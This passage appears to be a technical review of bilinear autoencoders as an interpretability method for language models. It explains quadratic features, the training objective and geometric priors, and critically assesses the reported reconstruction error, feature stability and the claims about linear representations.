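The TinyLlama experiment supports a weaker version of the argument. A model with SwiGLU layers can become bilinear after little extra training, and models trained with either layer from the start reach similar losses. The two architectures could still use different internal mechanisms to predict text. General findings, such as how autoencoder training affects the number of important eigenvectors, seem more likely to carry over than a specific circuit. The researcher expects larger differences in attention, because bilinear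 attention spreads its weights over more tokens than softmax attention does.

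## Quadratic features in the activations of ordinary language models

A bilinear autoencoder uses quadratic terms to read a model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. Fitting a polynomial to an ordinary layer, or training the layer until it is bilinear, instead replaces part of the model with something simpler. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained bilinear autoencoders on a small language model. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, revised the architecture and ran more experiments. "Manifold" here loosely means a curve or surface on which activations lie.

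### What one direction cannot detect

A standard sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction w, and the feature is active when w·x is large enough. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin of the (x₁, x₂) plane. No linear function measures how far a point is from the centre, because a linear function takes opposite values at opposite points and so can only be constant on the circle if it is zero everywhere. The quadratic function x₁² + x₂² equals 1 on the whole circle, 0 at the centre and 4 at (2, 0).

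The function x₁² + x₂² can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A quadratic feature in a language model has the same form with a much larger Q. If Q has low rank, the feature depends on only a few directions in the activation. The signs of Q's eigenvalues determine the shape formed by inputs that give the same value. In two dimensions, this shape is an ellipse if both eigenvalues are positive. It is a hyperbola if one is positive and the other negative, as in x₁² − x₂², and the feature is then strongly positive when the input has a large component along the first direction and a small one along the second.

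The function has no linear terms, so it measures distance from the origin. A similar function works for a circle centred on (a, b) if another coordinate x₃ is always close to 1, because (x₁ − ax₃)² + (x₂ − bx₃)² also has rank two.

Dooms and colleagues write that a circle needs a feature of rank two. Such a feature identifies the plane of the circle but has the same value for every day. Reconstructing the position on the circle requires two more features, such as x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂.

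### The architecture and its training objective

The encoder is a bilinear layer that computes the strengths z = D(Lx ⊙ Rx), where each strength is z_i = xᵀQ_i x. The decoder adds up the same matrices Q_i, weighted by the strengths, to approximate xxᵀ, the matrix of all products x_i x_j. Each z_i is a weighted sum of these products, so the whole autoencoder is linear in them. It has no activation function, so nothing sets weak features to exactly zero. Like any bilinear layer without biases, it can't distinguish x from −x.

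For vectors with 1,024 entries, xxᵀ has about a million entries per token. The researchers avoid building it by expanding the squared error:

|Σ_i z_i Q_i − xxᵀ|² = Σ_ij z_i z_j K_ij − 2 Σ_i z_i² + |x|⁴.

Here K_ij is the sum of the products of matching entries of Q_i and Q_j. For example, with the single feature x₁² and the input (1, 2), the feature's strength is 1. The reconstruction gets one entry of xxᵀ right but misses the other three, which are 2, 2 and 4. The squared error is 4 + 4 + 16 = 24, and the formula gives 1 − 2 + 25 = 24. If the Q matrices are taken directly from the weights, without symmetrising, then K = D[(LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ)]Dᵀ, which needs only ordinary matrix products and an elementwise product.

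Training minimises this error divided by |x|⁴, plus a penalty on how densely each feature is active. If a feature has strengths z over n tokens, its density is

(|z|₁/|z|₂ − 1)/(√n − 1),

where |z|₁ adds the absolute values and |z|₂ is the usual length. The strengths (1, 0, 0, 0) have density 0, and (1, 1, 1, 1) have density 1. Halving all strengths leaves the density unchanged, so the autoencoder can't satisfy the penalty by shrinking everything. The 2026 version first subtracts a learned offset from each feature's strengths. A feature that is 1 on almost every token, like the one for the circle, then also counts as sparse.

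### From the 2025 version to the 2026 version

In the basic 2025 version, each feature was a single product (l·x)(r·x). Dooms and Gauderis also tried ordering the features by importance and passing them through a narrower layer that mixes them. To find multi-dimensional structure, they searched the mixing weights for groups of interacting features, combined the ten strongest in a group and computed the eigenvectors of the result.

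The 2026 version learns these groups during training and drops the ordering. It compares three constraints on D, which the researchers call geometric priors:

| Prior | Constraint on D | Products per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | identity matrix | 1 |
| Composite | 0.1% of entries are nonzero | about 16 on average |
| Quadratic | none | up to 16,384 |

An atomic feature is meant to be a square, (w·x)², but the published code keeps L and R separate, so the feature can still have one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

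Dooms and colleagues also prove that atomic features are far more selective than linear ones, but their theorem uses different thresholds on w·x for the two. For random unit vectors with 1,024 entries, (w·x)² exceeds ½ about 10⁵⁶ times less often than w·x does. However, (w·x)² exceeds ½ when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the linear feature also has a threshold of 0.71, the atomic feature is active twice as often.

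### What the weights show without data

A trained autoencoder's weights give each feature's eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and therefore its rank, its shape and the directions it depends on. They also show how much two features overlap and how similar two autoencoders are, without running either autoencoder on text.

The weights don't show what a feature means or which of the inputs it allows actually occur. The feature x₁² + x₂² could belong to a circle of weekdays or to two unrelated concepts, one along each axis. One randomly chosen feature in the 2025 paper has "world", "global" and "international" on one side and "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other, and Dooms and Gauderis see no deeper connection between the two groups. To tell such cases apart, they have to project real activations onto the top three eigenvectors and look at the plot.

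### Reconstruction error

The main 2026 experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, an ordinary language model with 1,024-entry vectors, and autoencoders with 8,192 features. Across the even layers, the quadratic prior gave the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic one. Dooms and colleagues take this as evidence that composite features capture structure that atomic ones miss. But the quadratic prior includes the composite one as a special case, and the composite prior includes the atomic one. With the same number of features, the best possible error therefore has to follow this order on any data, even noise, so only the size of the gaps could be informative.

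The linear baseline was a TopK sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the 32 strongest features for each token. It reconstructs x instead of xxᵀ, so the researchers converted its error to the equivalent error in xxᵀ. If x and its reconstruction both have length one and the squared error is s, the converted error is 2s − s²/2, so an error of 0.2 becomes 0.38. After this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders did better on most layers. Results on Gemma-3-1B were similar. On Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have twice as many entries, both kinds of autoencoder did much worse.

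The comparison still favours the bilinear autoencoder, which can use all 8,192 strengths on every token while the baseline can use only 32. In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis also tried keeping only the strongest quadratic features, and needed more than 500 per token for a competitive error. Training was also very short. The 2026 paper reports about 8 million tokens, though its batch size and number of steps give about 17 million. Researchers often train standard sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens or more, so this baseline may be far from its best. The results show that quadratic features reconstruct products well, but not that they describe an activation more briefly than directions do.

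### How common multi-dimensional structure is

At layer 18 of the Qwen model, five eigenvectors capture most composite features well, and a minority need more. Under the quadratic prior, most features have full rank. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-rank structure doesn't appear unless the training requires it. The composite features therefore have low rank at least partly because of the constraint, which allows an average of only about 16 products per feature.

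The examples are still interesting. One composite feature places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another responds to "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici, and its plot runs from the English "of" in Joan of Arc to unrelated uses of "de". A third is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". A feature for the United States has small clusters around the separate tokens of "U.S.". In the 2025 version, the first digits of years formed a circle not centred on the origin.

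The researchers picked these by hand. In 2025, they inspected about 50 candidates and found that most concepts were represented linearly, though roughly half of the plots also had some nonlinear structure. The 2026 paper shows six features chosen by index, after leaving out two that were active on most tokens. Two of the six look mainly linear, and the other four more like clusters. Clusters may be useful to find, but they're weaker evidence of a curved representation than a circle would be.

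### Stable subspaces, unstable features

If two autoencoders trained on the same activations find different features, it's unclear which describes the model. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the density penalty. Even when matched as well as possible, individual features agreed by only 15–50%. The subspaces they span agreed by more than 90% when the density was similar. Individual features agreed even less between different priors, but the subspaces remained highly similar.

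These subspaces lie in the 524,800-dimensional space of products, not in the space of activations. Two random 8,192-dimensional subspaces would agree by less than 2%, so the agreement is far above chance.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose one autoencoder has the features x₁² and x₂², and another has (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2. Their reconstructions are identical for every input, but an interpreter would see two separate directions in the first autoencoder and a circle and a hyperbola in the second.

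More generally, an autoencoder that is linear in the products has its lowest error when its features span the products' leading principal components, the combinations that contribute most to the data. Any rotation of these features gives the same error, so the data determine only the subspace, and the density penalty and the constraint on D have to determine the features within it. This makes the stability of the subspace less surprising. It is also a problem for the geometric examples, because if individual features differ between runs, the shape of a feature may depend on the run as much as on the model.

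The atomic prior should leave less freedom, because most rotations turn a single product into a sum of several. Two atomic autoencoders with exactly the same subspace would normally have the same features, for reasons similar to those behind the uniqueness theorems for CP decompositions. But with 90% agreement, the difference between two equally large reconstruction maps is still 45% of the size of either, which is enough for many features to differ.

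The 2025 results look better. Autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization had a global similarity above 99%. Individual features scored between 0.5 and 0.6 across different penalties. However, even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8 because its features overlap, so the true disagreement is smaller than a score of 0.5 suggests.

The formula for global similarity in the 2026 paper needs correcting. It compares the matrices K, which contain only the overlaps between an autoencoder's own features. An autoencoder with the features x₁² and x₂² would therefore score 1 against one with x₃² and x₄², although their features have nothing in common. The 2025 paper compares the complete map from products to reconstructed products, which would give 0. The result still holds if the 2026 formula is a misprint, but if the researchers computed the similarity as printed,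 it doesn't show that the subspaces agree.

### The same pattern in standard sparse autoencoders

The features of standard sparse autoencoders also vary with the random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between initializations.

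Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. The unstable features mattered much less for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, and they often responded to surface patterns such as parts of words. As a group, the unstable features spanned similar subspaces in every run, but these subspaces had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so a good deal of overlap would occur by chance.

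Their synthetic test, which gives clearer evidence, used data generated from 100 known directions, 80 in general position and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found similar subspaces for them. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this is one way instability can arise, and that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

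Standard autoencoders thus have many individually stable features, at least in GPT-2. The bilinear papers report only average agreement, so we don't know whether a subset of their quadratic features is also stable. Sorting these features by how often they reappear would show which of the plotted shapes to trust.

### Are concepts linear directions?

Dooms and colleagues say that their results challenge the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that each concept has its own direction. The reconstruction results don't, because linear concepts would also produce quadratic structure. If an activation is the sum of 32 directions, multiplying it by itself gives 528 pairwise terms, including squares. A feature for two different directions has rank two, even though both concepts are linear. The number of pairwise terms could also explain why the 2025 autoencoders needed more than 500 features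 per token.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer more direct evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, where they found that activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days form curved arrangements. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday smoothly changed the model's predictions, so the arrangement affects behaviour. Standard autoencoders spread each curve over many features that respond to small, overlapping parts of it.

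A good reconstruction has to preserve the curve, so Bhalla and colleagues don't conclude that such autoencoders have failed. However, nobody can see the curve by looking at one feature at a time. Several directions can represent a circle together, just as Q has several eigenvectors. The evidence therefore counts against representing every concept with a single direction, but directions remain useful as building blocks.

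### From activations to computation

The digit classifier computed xᵀQx as its score, but a language model studied with a bilinear autoencoder need not compute xᵀQx anywhere. A feature at layer 18 describes where activations lie, but not how earlier layers put them there or whether later layers use the arrangement. The "for instance" feature could reflect a distinction that the model uses to predict the next word, or a by-product of other computations. Removing the feature and measuring the effect on predictions would help to decide between these explanations, but Dooms and Gauderis leave such tests to future work. On the project page for *Bilinear Autoencoders*, they also say that much remains to be verified.

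Quadratic features would be more closely connected to a model's computation if its MLP layers were bilinear. One could then write each output of a layer approximately as a weighted sum of quadratic features, with weights that come from the two sets of matrices alone. The SwiGLU layers in the Qwen models don't allow this, and neither paper tries it on a bilinear model.
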